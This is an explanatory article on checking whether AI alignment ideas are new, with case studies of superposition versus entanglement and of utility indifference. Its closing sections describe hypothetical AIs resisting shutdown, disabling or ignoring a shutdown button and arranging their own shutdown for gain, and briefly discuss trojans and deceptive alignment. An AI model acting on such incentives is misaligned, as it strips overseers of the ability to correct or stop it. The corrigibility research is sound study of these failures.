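# Checking whether an AI alignment idea is new when prior work is spread over forums, blogs and preprints

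## Where alignment ideas are published and what a novelty check can show

AI alignment is research on how to make AI systems do what their designers and users intend, and keep doing it as they become more capable. It draws on machine learning, mathematics, economics and philosophy. Much of it first appeared on forums and blogs, where professors, employees of AI companies and amateurs all write, rather than in academic journals.

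A novelty check is a search of earlier work to find out whether anyone has already stated, tested or refuted an idea. Prior work means anything earlier that states the same idea, whether it is a paper, a post, a comment, a wiki page or a private note. Novelty checks are difficult in alignment because prior work is scattered over several kinds of place, some much harder to search than others.

### The channels

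arXiv is a free online archive of preprints, which are papers that authors make public before, or without, peer review. It is the easiest of the channels to search. A paper there normally has an abstract, a reference list and a date, and academic search engines index it. But much alignment work never gets there. A first-time author may need an endorsement from someone who has already published on arXiv, and moderators turn some submissions away without giving reasons, including some that began as well-regarded forum posts. Turning a post into a paper can also take anything from an hour to more than a hundred hours, and many authors don't bother.

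LessWrong is a community blog and forum about reasoning well. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in March 2009 and seeded it with his contributions to an earlier group blog, according to the wiki of the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, where alignment ideas also appear. The Alignment Forum is less formal than arXiv but more formal than LessWrong. It opened as a beta in July 2018 and in full on 29 October 2018, and its founders wanted a hub where established researchers could talk and newcomers could join them, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* page. Everything on the Alignment Forum is also on LessWrong, and the Alignment Forum's members and moderators choose which LessWrong posts and comments to carry over. Searching only the Alignment Forum therefore misses anything that wasn't carried over, and searching both sites covers no more than searching LessWrong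 alone.

AI companies also publish research notes on their own blogs, often without the abstract or formal references a paper would have. Many ideas appear only in comments on someone else's post, or in the short informal notes that LessWrong users collect on a personal page.

Searchers cannot easily filter these sites by kind of document, because a post's format doesn't show a search engine which kind it is. One reply in *How to cite LessWrong as an academic source*, a question thread from a student writing a dissertation, compares different LessWrong posts to primary sources, news, unreviewed papers, white papers and textbook chapters.

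Google Scholar, which many academics use to search the literature, picks up only part of this material. Its *Inclusion Guidelines for Webmasters* largely explain why. A site must consist primarily of scholarly articles, and each article needs its own web address and must show either its full text or a complete abstract by the author. The software looks for tags that give the title, author and date, and tries to infer them from the layout if the tags are missing. References should be formal citations, without free-form commentary, under a heading such as "References". A forum post usually cites by linking a phrase in mid-sentence, so the software finds no reference list, which breaks the chain of citations that a reader of papers would follow backwards and forwards. Comments are even harder to index because they have no titles and share a page with dozens of others.

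These rules are looser in practice than they look. One participant in *Google Scholar is now listing some EA Forum posts* counted about 48 links from that forum in the index. The count is old and came from the "site:" search operator, which Google Scholar warns against using to measure coverage. Other participants noticed that some titles were wrong, and a developer of the forum noted that many users write under pseudonyms, which defeats a search by author. In *What are the requirements for being citable*, a LessWrong discussion, a commenter doubted that LessWrong as a whole could satisfy Google Scholar and thought the Alignment Forum had a better chance. But in a comment on the January 2023 post *Citability of LessWrong and the Alignment Forum*, the owner of the personal website gwern.net reported getting the site indexed with little more than a handful of tags.

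That post proposed that the two sites offer ready-made academic citations, and its author admitted to not having searched long for an earlier proposal. *Sayhan Yalvacer's Shortform* later proposed the same tool. The discussion below it turned to the earlier post, whose comments also suggested indexing by Google Scholar, which apparently had not occurred to Yalvacer. This looks like a small case of rediscovery, reaching an idea independently after someone else has recorded it. It did almost no harm here, but Yalvacer could have used the earlier suggestion from the start, and earlier threads will likewise hold useful material for people whose ideas take months to work out.

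Some evidence from medicine suggests that work without an abstract is harder to find. Ewald and colleagues (2022) looked at 265 references that a database had indexed but that searches for systematic reviews had failed to find. Of these, 30% had no abstract, compared with 11% of the references that the searches did find. The missed references were also older, with 28% dating from before 1991, compared with 17% of those found. Forum posts are not medical articles, and searching their full text partly makes up for the lack of an abstract. Still, an abstract restates the idea in general terms that a stranger might search for, and most posts have no such passage.

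### Three senses of "new"

People who call an idea new may mean any of three things. It can be new to its author, which depends only on what that person has already come across, so no search can test it. It can be new to the community, meaning that the people now working on the subject do not know it, and the way to test this is to ask them. Or it can be new in the record, meaning that no earlier document states it.

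An idea can be new to the community even though it is already in the written record, for example if a 2012 post states it but nobody remembers the post. A research group may also have discussed an idea for a year without writing it down, so that it is missing from the record. A novelty check directly tests only whether an idea is in the record, and it can't cover all of that record, because private notes count as prior work and an outsider's search cannot reach them. A careful author can therefore claim only that a search of the places they list found no earlier statement.

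Credit for an idea depends on whether it is new to the record, but its usefulness depends more on whether it is new to the community. A clear restatement of a forgotten idea, with a link to the old post, helps readers even though the idea isn't original.

Readers who judge proposals can make mistakes too. A duplicated dismissal happens when someone answers or rejects the same proposal again from scratch, because the earlier answer was hard to find or nobody linked to it. A mistaken dismissal happens when someone rejects a new idea because it resembles an old one. Two standard measures of a search are recall, the share of the relevant existing documents that it finds, and precision, the share of the documents it returns that are relevant. Low recall leads to rediscovery and duplicated dismissal because the search misses the earlier statement or answer. Mistaken dismissal can happen even when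 the search misses nothing, because the reader has found a similar idea and wrongly treats it as the same one.

### The vocabulary problem

A keyword search fails when the searcher and the earlier author chose different words, which happens far more often than people expect. *The Vocabulary Problem in Human-System Communication* (Furnas, Landauer and colleagues, 1987) examines the terms that people spontaneously pick for objects in five areas of computer use. In every area, the probability that two people favoured the same term was below 0.20. *Lexical Entrainment in Spontaneous Dialog* (Brennan, 1996) gives the range as 0.07 to 0.18.

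The same four researchers had earlier described such experiments at length in the Bell System Technical Journal's *Human Factors and Behavioral Science* (1983). In one, 48 secretarial and high school students wrote instructions for a typist who had to correct a marked-up text. The text contained two examples of each of 25 sorts of correction (insert, delete, move, change or transpose, applied to anything from a blank to a paragraph). The researchers reduced each instruction to its main verb. Two people used the same verb for the same correction 8% of the time. When one person described the same sort of correction twice, they used the same verb only 34% of the time. So a researcher who searches for the word that seems obvious today may miss even their own old notes.

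Cooking teachers, despite their expertise, were not noticeably better than other cooks at choosing index words for recipes that people would look for. A modest list of synonyms did not solve the problem either. For everyday objects, 15 stored names per object still missed 20 to 40% of the words people used. It did help to record every word people used, including rare ones, and to offer several guesses at what each might mean. The rare words also tended to be slightly more discriminating than the common ones. This helps searchers somewhat, because an unusual technical term, once they have learned it, often leads straight to the right documents.

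The simulated system in these experiments had to match a word or short phrase supplied by the participants, but a modern full-text search can match any word in a long post. The 10 to 20% figure therefore shouldn't be read as a search engine's recall. In one respect, though, the experiments were easier than a novelty check, because they used familiar things, such as a robin or a raisin, that already have settled names, whereas a new alignment idea has none and its author often coins one.

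Brennan's own experiments suggest why communities come to use different terms. Pairs of people who could not see each other had to put identical sets of picture cards in the same order, so they had to agree on how to refer to, say, one fish among several. The partners soon settled on a shared expression, and about half the time they kept using it even when "fish" would have been enough. In a related study, the chance that people in two different conversations would use the same term for the same common object was only 10%. If forums and academic subfields behave like very long conversations, each will settle on its own terms, which the others will find hard to understand. This extrapolates from pairs of people to thousands, but it fits how specialists talk.

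Full descriptions do better than single words. In another experiment in the Bell System Technical Journal, 337 university students described common objects without naming them, and 25 other people guessed the object correctly about 80% of the time. This is a reason to describe an idea in a paragraph to somebody who knows the field, as well as searching by keyword.

### How much an empty search proves

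Suppose a search turns up nothing. How likely is it that the idea exists in the record all the same? The answer depends on two numbers: the probability p, before the search, that the idea already exists, and the recall r of the search. The chance that the idea exists although the search found nothing is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + 1 − p].

The formula is Bayes' theorem. To illustrate it with invented numbers, take 1,000 ideas and let p be 0.6, so that 600 already exist in the record and 400 do not. A search with a recall of 0.7 finds 420 of the 600 and misses 180. The searcher therefore finds no prior work for 580 ideas, made up of the 180 misses and the 400 new ideas, so 31% of the ideas that look new (180 of 580) are old. With a recall of 0.95, the search misses only 30, and the share falls to 7% (30 of 430).

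The table gives the same calculation for other invented values.

| Chance before the search that the idea exists (p) | Recall 0.5 | Recall 0.7 | Recall 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 31% | 7% |
| 0.9 | 82% | 73% | 31% |

An empty search multiplies the odds that the idea exists by 1 − r. An excellent search for a simple idea on a crowded topic (p = 0.9, r = 0.95) therefore leaves the same odds (0.45) that the idea exists as a mediocre search for a less obvious one (p = 0.6, r = 0.7).

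The formula depends on two assumptions. The first is that searchers recognise the idea when they see it and do not mistake something else for it, which is hard when the notation and motivation differ. The second is that r, the share of relevant documents that a search finds, equals the chance that it finds this idea. That holds if the idea appears in one document of average visibility. If it appears in two documents, and the search has an independent 0.7 chance of finding each, the chance of missing both is only 0.09, and the 31% above drops to 12%. But two documents from the same part of the field probably use the same unfamiliar words, so a search that misses one will tend to miss the other.

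The value of p is a judgement, though researchers who have thoroughly checked many of their own ideas could use the share that turned out to be old. r is harder to estimate, because someone who has searched for an afternoon and found nothing can't directly tell whether the search's recall was 0.5 or 0.95.

### Estimating what two searches both missed

Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, then catching a second batch and counting how many are marked. Spoor, Airey and colleagues (1996) applied this method to documents in *Use of the capture-recapture technique to evaluate the completeness of systematic literature searches*. If one search finds M relevant documents, another finds n, and m appear in both, the estimated total number of relevant documents is N = M × n / m.

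In another example with invented numbers, one search finds 20 relevant posts and papers, a second finds 15, and 10 are in both. The second search found 10 of the first search's 20 documents, so its recall is about one half. If its 15 documents are half of the total, there are 30 in all. Together the searches found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 of them, so 5 were missed and the combined recall is 25/30, or 83%. With this recall and p = 0.6, the earlier formula gives a 20% chance that an idea neither search found has already been published.

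When a novelty check finds nothing, there is no overlap to count. The searcher has to run the estimate on documents about the surrounding topic and assume that the idea would be about as easy to find as those documents. Small counts also make the estimate imprecise. Spoor and colleagues recommend a formula by the statistician Douglas Chapman for small samples. With the counts above, it gives a total of about 29.5 documents, with a 95% interval that runs up to about 36, so anywhere from 0 to 11 documents could remain unseen.

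Under good conditions, the method gives precise estimates. Spoor and colleagues compared a search of Medline, the medical database, with a hand search of one journal, *Diabetic Medicine*, for reports of randomised trials over almost eleven years. They estimated that there were 160 articles in all and that both searches had missed 2 of them (interval 0 to 6). *Capture-mark-recapture to estimate the number of missed articles for systematic reviews in surgery* reports a review that included 40 articles and had missed an estimated 3. Kastner, Straus and Goldsmith (2007), in *Estimating the Horizon of Articles to Decide When to Stop Searching*, tested the estimate as a rule for when a reviewer may stop, a decision that anyone checking an idea for novelty also has to make. Khabsa and Giles (2014), in *The Number of Scholarly Documents on the Public Web*, used the overlap between two academic search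 engines to estimate that at least 114 million English-language scholarly documents were online, nearly 100 million of them in Google Scholar.

These calculations assume that the two searches are independent. Spoor and colleagues warn that the estimate comes out too low when a document found by one search is more likely than others to turn up in the second. This is normal in alignment, because the same person tends to run both searches with the same words. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 60 relevant documents exist, of which 30 use the searcher's vocabulary and 30 use another. Both searches reach only the first 30, finding 20 and 15 documents with 10 in common. Because these counts are the same as before, the searcher again estimates 30 documents with 5 unseen, and can't tell from the counts that 35 are actually unseen. The combined recall is 42%, not 83%, and the chance that an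 idea neither search found exists anyway is 47%, not the 20% the searcher calculated.

The worst case is to run the same query on LessWrong and then on the Alignment Forum. If both searches work equally well, the first will already have found every document that the second finds, so m equals n and the estimated number of missing documents is zero. Searching only arXiv and then only LessWrong causes the opposite error. Few documents appear on both, so the overlap is close to zero and the estimated total is far too large. A useful pair of searches covers the same sources by different methods. For instance, one might use keywords, while the other follows links and citations from a known post or starts from the suggestions of a colleague trained in a different field, who would call the idea something else.

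## Superposition and entanglement: one problem studied under two names

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained AI model. Since about 2017, AI safety researchers in this field have worked on a problem they call polysemanticity or superposition. Academics in machine learning had already been studying a similar problem, which they called entanglement. In 2023 Stephen Casper, a doctoral student at MIT, argued that the two were the same problem and that the safety researchers' contributions were less new than they looked. Whether he was right depends on how similar two ideas must be to count as the same.

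### Five features in two neurons

A neural network turns its input into lists of numbers, each of which measures how active one neuron is. A feature is a property of the input, such as a dog's snout in a picture. Many neurons track several features, which makes the model harder to understand than if each tracked only one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

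*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), written mostly by researchers at the AI company Anthropic, reproduced the effect in a tiny network. The network had to compress five features into two numbers and recover all five. When the features were nearly always present, it gave the two most important ones a number each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon.

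A simplified example with invented values shows why rare features are easier to pack together. A network represents five features, each either on or off, as five arrows of length 1 drawn from the same point, 72 degrees apart. The network stores the sum of the arrows that are on. To read a feature, it measures how far that sum reaches along the feature's own arrow. If only feature 1 is on, feature 1 reads 1, its two neighbours read 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees) and the two far features read −0.81. The network then subtracts 0.31 from every reading and replaces negative results with zero. This leaves 0.69 for feature 1 and zero for the others, and rescaling brings the 0.69 back to 1.

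When features 1 and 3 are on together, each reads 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, which drops to zero after the subtraction. Feature 2, which lies between them and is off, reads 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62 and is left with 0.31. So the network misses both features that are present and detects one that isn't. Elhage and colleagues call these errors interference. If each feature is on 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are on together in only about 8% of inputs. If each is on half the time, that rises to 81%, and storing all five is no longer worth the errors.

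The neurons in this example are hard to read for the same reason. A neuron that lies along the arrow of feature 1 is also active for features 2 and 5, so its activity alone doesn't show which of the three is on. Larger networks can pack in many more features this way. A space with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

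### Four terms and their dates

"Distributed coding" is the oldest of the terms. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986) contrasts it with local representation, which uses one computing element for each thing represented. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto define a distributed representation as a many-to-many relationship, in which many neurons represent each concept and each neuron helps to represent many concepts.

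Elhage and colleagues borrow an example from Simon Thorpe's 1989 paper *Local vs. Distributed Coding*. Sixteen items come in four shapes and four colours. A local code needs sixteen neurons, one per item. A code with separate neurons for shapes and colours needs eight, and a binary code needs only four, because 2⁴ = 16. People have called both of the last two codes distributed, but only the binary code resembles superposition. A search for "distributed representation" will therefore return much work on a different subject.

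The term "entanglement" comes from research on learning useful representations of data. Casper dates its use in deep learning to Bengio and colleagues, and the rough idea to at least 2007. In *Representation Learning* (2012), Bengio, Courville and Vincent wanted representations to "disentangle the factors of variation", for example by separating objects from their shadows. Later that year, *Disentangling Factors of Variation via Generative Entangling* (2012) described a face's identity and expression as entangled factors in a photograph. *Deep Learning of Representations* (2013) gives a testable definition, under which a representation is disentangled if a simple transformation of it, such as a linear one, predicts the underlying factors, ideally from only a few of its elements.

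"Polysemantic" describes a single neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Chris Olah and colleagues showed such neurons in *Feature Visualization* (2017) and called them polysemantic in *Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits* (2020), which also used "superposition". Both words had close precedents in research on language. In *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016), Arora, Li and colleagues found that the senses of a polysemous word lie in "linear superposition" within its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. By this they meant a weighted sum. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues narrowed "superposition" to its current meaning, that a network represents more features than it has dimensions.

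Superposition can cause polysemantic neurons, but superposition and polysemanticity are different, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) pointed out. An Alignment Forum post, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, lists three ways to get polysemantic neurons without superposition. In the simplest, the features are at right angles to each other but don't line up with the neurons. For example, one neuron might hold the sum of two features and another their difference. Both neurons respond to both features, yet adding or subtracting their values recovers each feature exactly.

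The table applies the four terms to three small codes. A code counts as distributed if it fits the many-to-many definition, and as entangled if reading a feature takes more than one neuron.

| Code | Distributed | Entangled | Polysemantic neurons | Superposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two features, one neuron each | No | No | No | No |
| Two features, stored as a sum and a difference | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
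| Five features in two neurons | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Superposition is therefore a special case of entanglement, and a harder one. Rotating the axes untangles the sum and the difference, but in two dimensions no rotation can give each of five features its own axis. Elhage and colleagues suggest that superposition may be a major reason disentanglement has been difficult. If so, the newer research adds to the older research by helping to explain an obstacle it faced.

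### Casper's charge

Casper made the charge in a series of blog posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. Casper wrote that most interpretability work in AI safety came from a few places whose members were closely connected through personal ties and the Alignment Forum, and who often advised newcomers to start projects rather than read the literature. Casper had co-written a survey of interpretability in 2022. One of its 21 subsections covered circuits, the approach most popular among safety researchers, which explains a model's behaviour by small groups of connected neurons. Work by the safety community made up a significant part of only four subsections.

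Casper's complaint about superposition was mainly with the 2017 and 2020 articles. They barely discussed the work on entanglement, although "entanglement" was then the more standard term, and Casper thought they had started a line of research that caused confusion and redundant work. Casper acknowledged that Elhage and colleagues discussed related work much more thoroughly.

One commenter replied that groups often study the same topic under different names, and that with hindsight a critic can find a forerunner for almost any paper. The commenter doubted that Casper could produce an older paper on entanglement with the same points and similar experiments. Casper answered that missing citations were not the only problem. Disentanglement researchers had produced useful methods for building more interpretable models while the safety community had not, Casper said, and the difference in terms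 had been a source of confusion for Casper too. Another commenter downvoted the post because restating an old idea in a new way has value, since people don't see every consequence of what they already know. Casper agreed that restating an idea can help in this way but saw no sign that it had here.

The commenter's demand for an older paper with similar points and experiments is a good test, but it gives different answers for different parts of the work on superposition. The general idea that a network can store more things than it has neurons was old by 2022. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this, citing Thorpe, Bengio and colleagues, and compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a list of mostly zeros from a few measurements. They claim novelty for showing that ordinary training produces superposition in a small network and for working out when it does. They knew of no earlier unambiguous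 demonstration, and neither Casper nor the commenters produced one. The charge is therefore fair against the earlier articles, which could have connected their problem to an established field, but it doesn't show that the 2022 experiments were a rediscovery.

Casper had a more specific complaint about another 2022 Anthropic paper, *Softmax Linear Units*. It introduced an activation function (the rule that sets a neuron's output) that makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that each is more likely to respond to one feature. Casper pointed out that researchers had used such competition against entanglement before, and that even AlexNet, a well-known image classifier from 2012, had a form of it. The paper included little discussion of such work. This is probably Casper's best example because the older work contains the mechanism as well as the problem, though the exact function may still have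 been new.

### Program synthesis, probing and trojans

Casper's other examples are weaker cases of rediscovery. One concerns program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs to meet a given specification. To explain a network mechanistically, a researcher must guess what procedure it carries out, then test the guess. Casper argued that this guessing amounts to program synthesis, or to translating between programming languages, and that both are known to be very hard at scale. Until then, researchers had explained only procedures simple enough for a person to write down.

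A commenter found this possible but far from obvious, and thought "reinventing" was much too strong a word. Another pointed out that safety researchers had already compared their work to reverse-engineering compiled software. Casper replied that they had drawn an analogy without taking any methods from it. The commenters are more convincing about novelty, since Casper names no earlier work that had already achieved what the circuits researchers were attempting. Casper did point them to useful reading, including papers on extracting decision trees from networks and on turning networks into short programs.

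Another example was contrast-consistent search, a 2022 method by Collin Burns and colleagues for training a probe, which is a small classifier trained on a model's internal activity to see what information it contains. They used pairs of opposite statements without labeling which were true, and required only that the probe's probabilities for the two statements add up to about one and not both be a half. Casper thought "contrastive probing" was a better name and "self-supervised" a better description than "unsupervised", but called these objections nitpicks. Casper also objected that the paper didn't engage with earlier research on probes, some of which had also done without labels. These comments give a later searcher good reason to look under "probing", but Casper doesn't cite an earlier probe trained by the same rule.

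Casper's last comparison was between trojans and deceptive alignment. A trojan is a hidden weakness that an attacker plants in a model, usually by tampering with its training data, so that the model misbehaves when a particular trigger appears. In deceptive alignment, which worries safety researchers, a model behaves well during training and testing while pursuing other aims. Casper said that detecting and fixing trojans is almost the same technical problem as detecting and fixing deceptive alignment. In a May 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he said this was because the bad behaviour in both cases has triggers that normal training and testing won't reveal.

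A commenter called this a big stretch, arguing that whether a model is deceptive depends partly on how it reasons, and that a deceptive model need not behave very differently from an honest one. A tool that finds hidden triggers should help against a deceptive model that has one, but may do nothing against a model that deceives people in small ways all the time. Casper also wrote that many safety researchers already understood the connection and didn't consider it a major blind spot, so these are two problems that may share tools.

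Commenters raised two more cases. One asked why the developers of causal scrubbing, a method for testing explanations of a network, had not engaged with similar research by Atticus Geiger and colleagues. One of the developers replied that they knew that research well and thought their own was importantly different, but had forgotten to cite it. An outsider reading the post could not have told whether they had forgotten the citation or did not know the research.

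The other case was finite factored sets, Scott Garrabrant's mathematical framework for causality. A commenter thought Garrabrant's followers were neglecting academic work on how to study causality before the variables are defined. Another commenter checked the survey cited in support and found that it posed the problem but gave no solution. The first commenter then clarified that the two approaches shared only a question. It would have been a mistake to dismiss Garrabrant's framework because others had already asked that question.

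### From word senses to sparse autoencoders

The usual remedy for superposition, sparse dictionary learning, is easier to trace to earlier work. It aims to find a long list of directions, called a dictionary, so that whatever the network is storing is the sum of just a few of them. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used this approach, also called sparse coding, in a 1997 paper on the brain's visual cortex.

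Arora and colleagues applied it to word embeddings. They argued that the embedding of a word like "tie" is roughly a weighted sum of the embeddings its separate senses would have had:

v(tie) ≈ α₁v(tie₁) + α₂v(tie₂) + α₃v(tie₃) + …

In their model, the weights are the relative frequencies of the senses. For example, if "tie" meant the garment 300 times and a drawn match 100 times, the weights would be 0.75 and 0.25. They tested this by choosing random pairs of words, replacing both words of each pair with a single made-up word, and comparing its embedding with the one their formula predicted. For GloVe, a widely used type of embedding, the average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction, was 0.91 with up to 1,000 pairs and 0.77 with 30,000.

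The formula alone isn't enough to recover a word's senses, because infinitely many combinations of vectors add up to the same total. So Arora and colleagues looked for a single dictionary of about 2,000 vectors that could represent each word using only a few of them. One vector might stand for clothing and help represent "tie", "shoe" and "jacket". They credited sparse coding to Olshausen and Field, and its application to word embeddings to a 2015 paper by Manaal Faruqui and colleagues.

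Language researchers kept using sparse codes, and *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) lists seven such papers from 2018 to 2023. Elhage and colleagues, who came from the study of neurons, proposed the same remedy in 2022. They described finding the directions as a relatively standard but huge sparse coding problem. For a large language model, the starting table might have millions of neurons on one side and billions of words or word fragments on the other, and the dictionary might need a thousand or more times as many entries as there are neurons.

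Elhage and colleagues cite Olshausen and Field but not Arora and colleagues, who had used sparse coding to separate a "superposition" of word senses six years earlier. They name two separate origins for the idea of superposition in neural networks, the work on polysemantic neurons and a 2019 paper that Olshausen co-wrote on storing several whole models in one set of weights. The work on word senses has a good claim to be a third. A likely reason for the omission is that people who study neurons don't think to look in research on word meanings. Different vocabulary can't explain it, because the word-sense paper has "polysemy" in its title and "superposition" in its abstract.

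Arora and colleagues made a different claim from Elhage and colleagues, since a weighted sum of senses doesn't require more features than dimensions. Their paper is prior work for the remedy more than for the hypothesis. The preprint first appeared in January 2016, but its current text cites work from 2017, so dating a particular sentence requires opening the earlier versions.

In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge posted an interim report on the Alignment Forum about a simple way to do the sparse coding. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to copy its input through a wide middle layer while keeping most of that layer at zero. If h is the network's activity, ĥ the copy and f the values in the middle layer, training minimises

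‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The squared term penalises a poor copy, the sum penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Arora and colleagues had solved an optimisation problem to find the code for each word, whereas an autoencoder learns to compute the code in a single step. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge tested an autoencoder on artificial data made from features they had chosen, so that they could check the answer. It recovered those features.

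Two papers in 2023 then applied sparse autoencoders to language models. Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, including Sharkey, wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*, which Saphra and Wiegreffe credit with inspiring a flurry of further work. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites both the forum post and the 2023 papers, so its readers can trace the method back to the forum. Someone who looked only at conference papers would date the method's use on language models about a year too late.

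### Two communities of interpretability researchers

Saphra and Wiegreffe explain how two groups came to study language models with similar methods while knowing little of each other. Olah coined "mechanistic interpretability" for work on image classifiers, to distinguish it from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a model's decision. The approach was new in that field. But in 2021 Olah's group turned to language models, whose internals researchers in natural language processing had been studying since at least 2016. By 2021 these researchers had their own workshop and a track at their main conference.

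The newcomers often came from outside language research, or outside machine learning altogether, and many joined out of concern about dangerous AI. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. The language researchers rarely read these, and many didn't know the newcomers' community existed. The newcomers' popular tutorials often began their literature reviews in 2021 or 2022, so a student who followed one would miss earlier work.

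When the newcomers began to publish at conferences, language researchers complained on social media that the newcomers were reinventing existing tools. Saphra and Wiegreffe give an example of misplaced credit involving activation patching, in which a researcher copies activity from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In a well-known guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic interpretability researcher, traced the technique to a 2022 paper, although two groups, including Geiger's, had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

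Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, and much of their evidence for the clash consists of social media posts, which are better evidence of irritation than of duplicated work. But they credit the newcomers with making the whole field popular and with discovering induction heads, pairs of components that work together to continue a repeated pattern. That discovery went beyond earlier studies of single components. By 2024 many language researchers called their own work mechanistic, so the label is a poor search term for anyone who wants only one community's papers.

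The divide appears to have narrowed since. Casper, Geiger and Nanda co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, and the paper cites Saphra and Wiegreffe on the meaning of "mechanistic". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field for AI safety, covers interpretability by design, which means building models whose features are easier to find. Casper complained in 2023 that safety researchers did too little of this.

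The newer terms have also spread. *Understanding AI from the Inside* states the superposition hypothesis as m ≫ d, where m is the number of features and d the number of dimensions. *From Approximation to Emergence* explains the hypothesis to readers interested in deep learning generally, and credits the toy models of Elhage and colleagues. A student who learns about the problem from such texts will naturally search for "superposition", but will also need to try "disentanglement", "distributed representation" and "sparse coding" to find most of the relevant work from before 2020.

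## Utility indifference: tracing a proposal through reports, papers, wiki pages and posts

An AI with almost any goal has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it would achieve less of that goal once shut down. One proposed remedy is to compensate the AI, in units of its own goal, for exactly what it would lose by being shut down. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute called this utility indifference in 2010. The idea has since appeared in papers, wiki pages, posts and comments, and people still arrive at versions of it on their own, so it makes a good worked example of a novelty check.

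### Paying an AI for what it would lose

The version that is easiest to work with comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, their word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. Their AI acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and acts again. It always picks the action with the highest expected utility, a number that measures how good an outcome is by the AI's own standards. Let N be the utility function for normal work and S the one for shutting down safely. The AI's overall utility U is then

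U = N, if nobody presses the button
U = S + f(a), if somebody does

f(a) = E[N | not pressed, a] − E[S | pressed, a].

Here a is the AI's first action, and E is the average it expects in the case described after the bar.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI expects a utility of 10 if nobody presses the button and 2 if somebody does. The compensation f is 10 − 2 = 8. Without the compensation, and with an even chance of a press, the AI expects 6. If blocking the button takes away 1 unit of utility, the AI can guarantee itself 9 by blocking it, so it does. With the compensation, it expects 10 whether or not anyone presses, and blocking would leave it with 9. If the AI instead expected 12 from being shut down, f would be −2, and it would have no reason to press the button itself.

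A fixed compensatory reward of 8 would soon stop working. An AI that won a lottery would expect more from normal work and would start protecting itself. An AI that suffered a setback would want somebody to press the button. The reward therefore has to change with the AI's prospects.

### Known flaws

The best-known flaw is that an indifferent AI has no reason to keep the button working. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI is writing software for construction machines. Software that halts the machines when somebody presses the button takes slightly more work to write, so it yields 9.9 if nobody presses. Software that ignores the button yields 10 if nobody presses and −100 if somebody does. But if somebody presses, the AI receives compensation of 10 − (−100) = 110 for the second choice, which raises its total from −100 to 10. The AI prefers 10 to 9.9, so it writes the software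 that ignores the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so however little work this saves and however large the disaster.

The other main flaw is that the AI can gain by arranging its own shutdown after bad luck, which Soares and colleagues call managing the news. In their example, a coin is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The AI could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button then always means heads, so E[N | not pressed] is 10, and the compensation raises the pressed case to 10 as well. Building the arm is therefore worth 10, so the AI builds it. An AI that couldn't reach its button might commit itself to doing damage after every bad outcome, so that people would press the button.

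*Utility indifference*, an article on Arbital, a website of alignment explainers, describes a repair that Chris Olah and Jessica Taylor proposed. The AI reasons as though something outside the world had set the button, whatever the arm does. Under that assumption, the coin still lands tails half the time and the arm is useless. But the AI also ignores real connections, such as the one between the button and the person reaching for it, so it may act or bet badly.

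*An Impossibility Proof Relevant to the Shutdown Problem and Corrigibility* presents a proof that no agent can robustly and coherently meet both a weak indifference condition and a requirement to bet sanely between actions that make shutdown equally likely. Anyone proposing a new formula for indifference should say which condition it does not meet.

### The publication trail

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, a short technical report, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to blow up an AI that turned against humanity. The report makes the AI indifferent to a random event, such as a quantum measurement, that decides whether the explosives go off. If u is the AI's original utility, its new utility in the worlds where they do go off is

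v = u − U(E₁) + U(E₀),

where E₁ and E₀ are the worlds with the same history up to the measurement in which the explosives do and don't go off, and U is the average utility in each set.

The subtraction and addition are the same as in f, but the event is different, which matters for the coin. The coin has already landed tails by the time of the measurement, so the AI receives only what it would have had by surviving with tails, which is nothing. The AI gains nothing from the arm either. The report cites none of its three references as a source for indifference.

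A commenter on Armstrong's LessWrong post *ai indifference through utility manipulation* raised much the same objection as the coin example: an agent indifferent to dying could buy a lottery ticket and arrange to die if it lost. Armstrong replied that the report compares only worlds with the same history, in which the agent has already lost the lottery, and the commenter agreed. Armstrong called the 2010 report the latest version of the idea, so the exchange almost certainly predates *Corrigibility*. Soares and colleagues don't cite the exchange, and their formula replaces the random event with the button press, so the objection applies again. The missing citation isn't evidence that they rediscovered the objection, since Armstrong is one of the paper's four authors.

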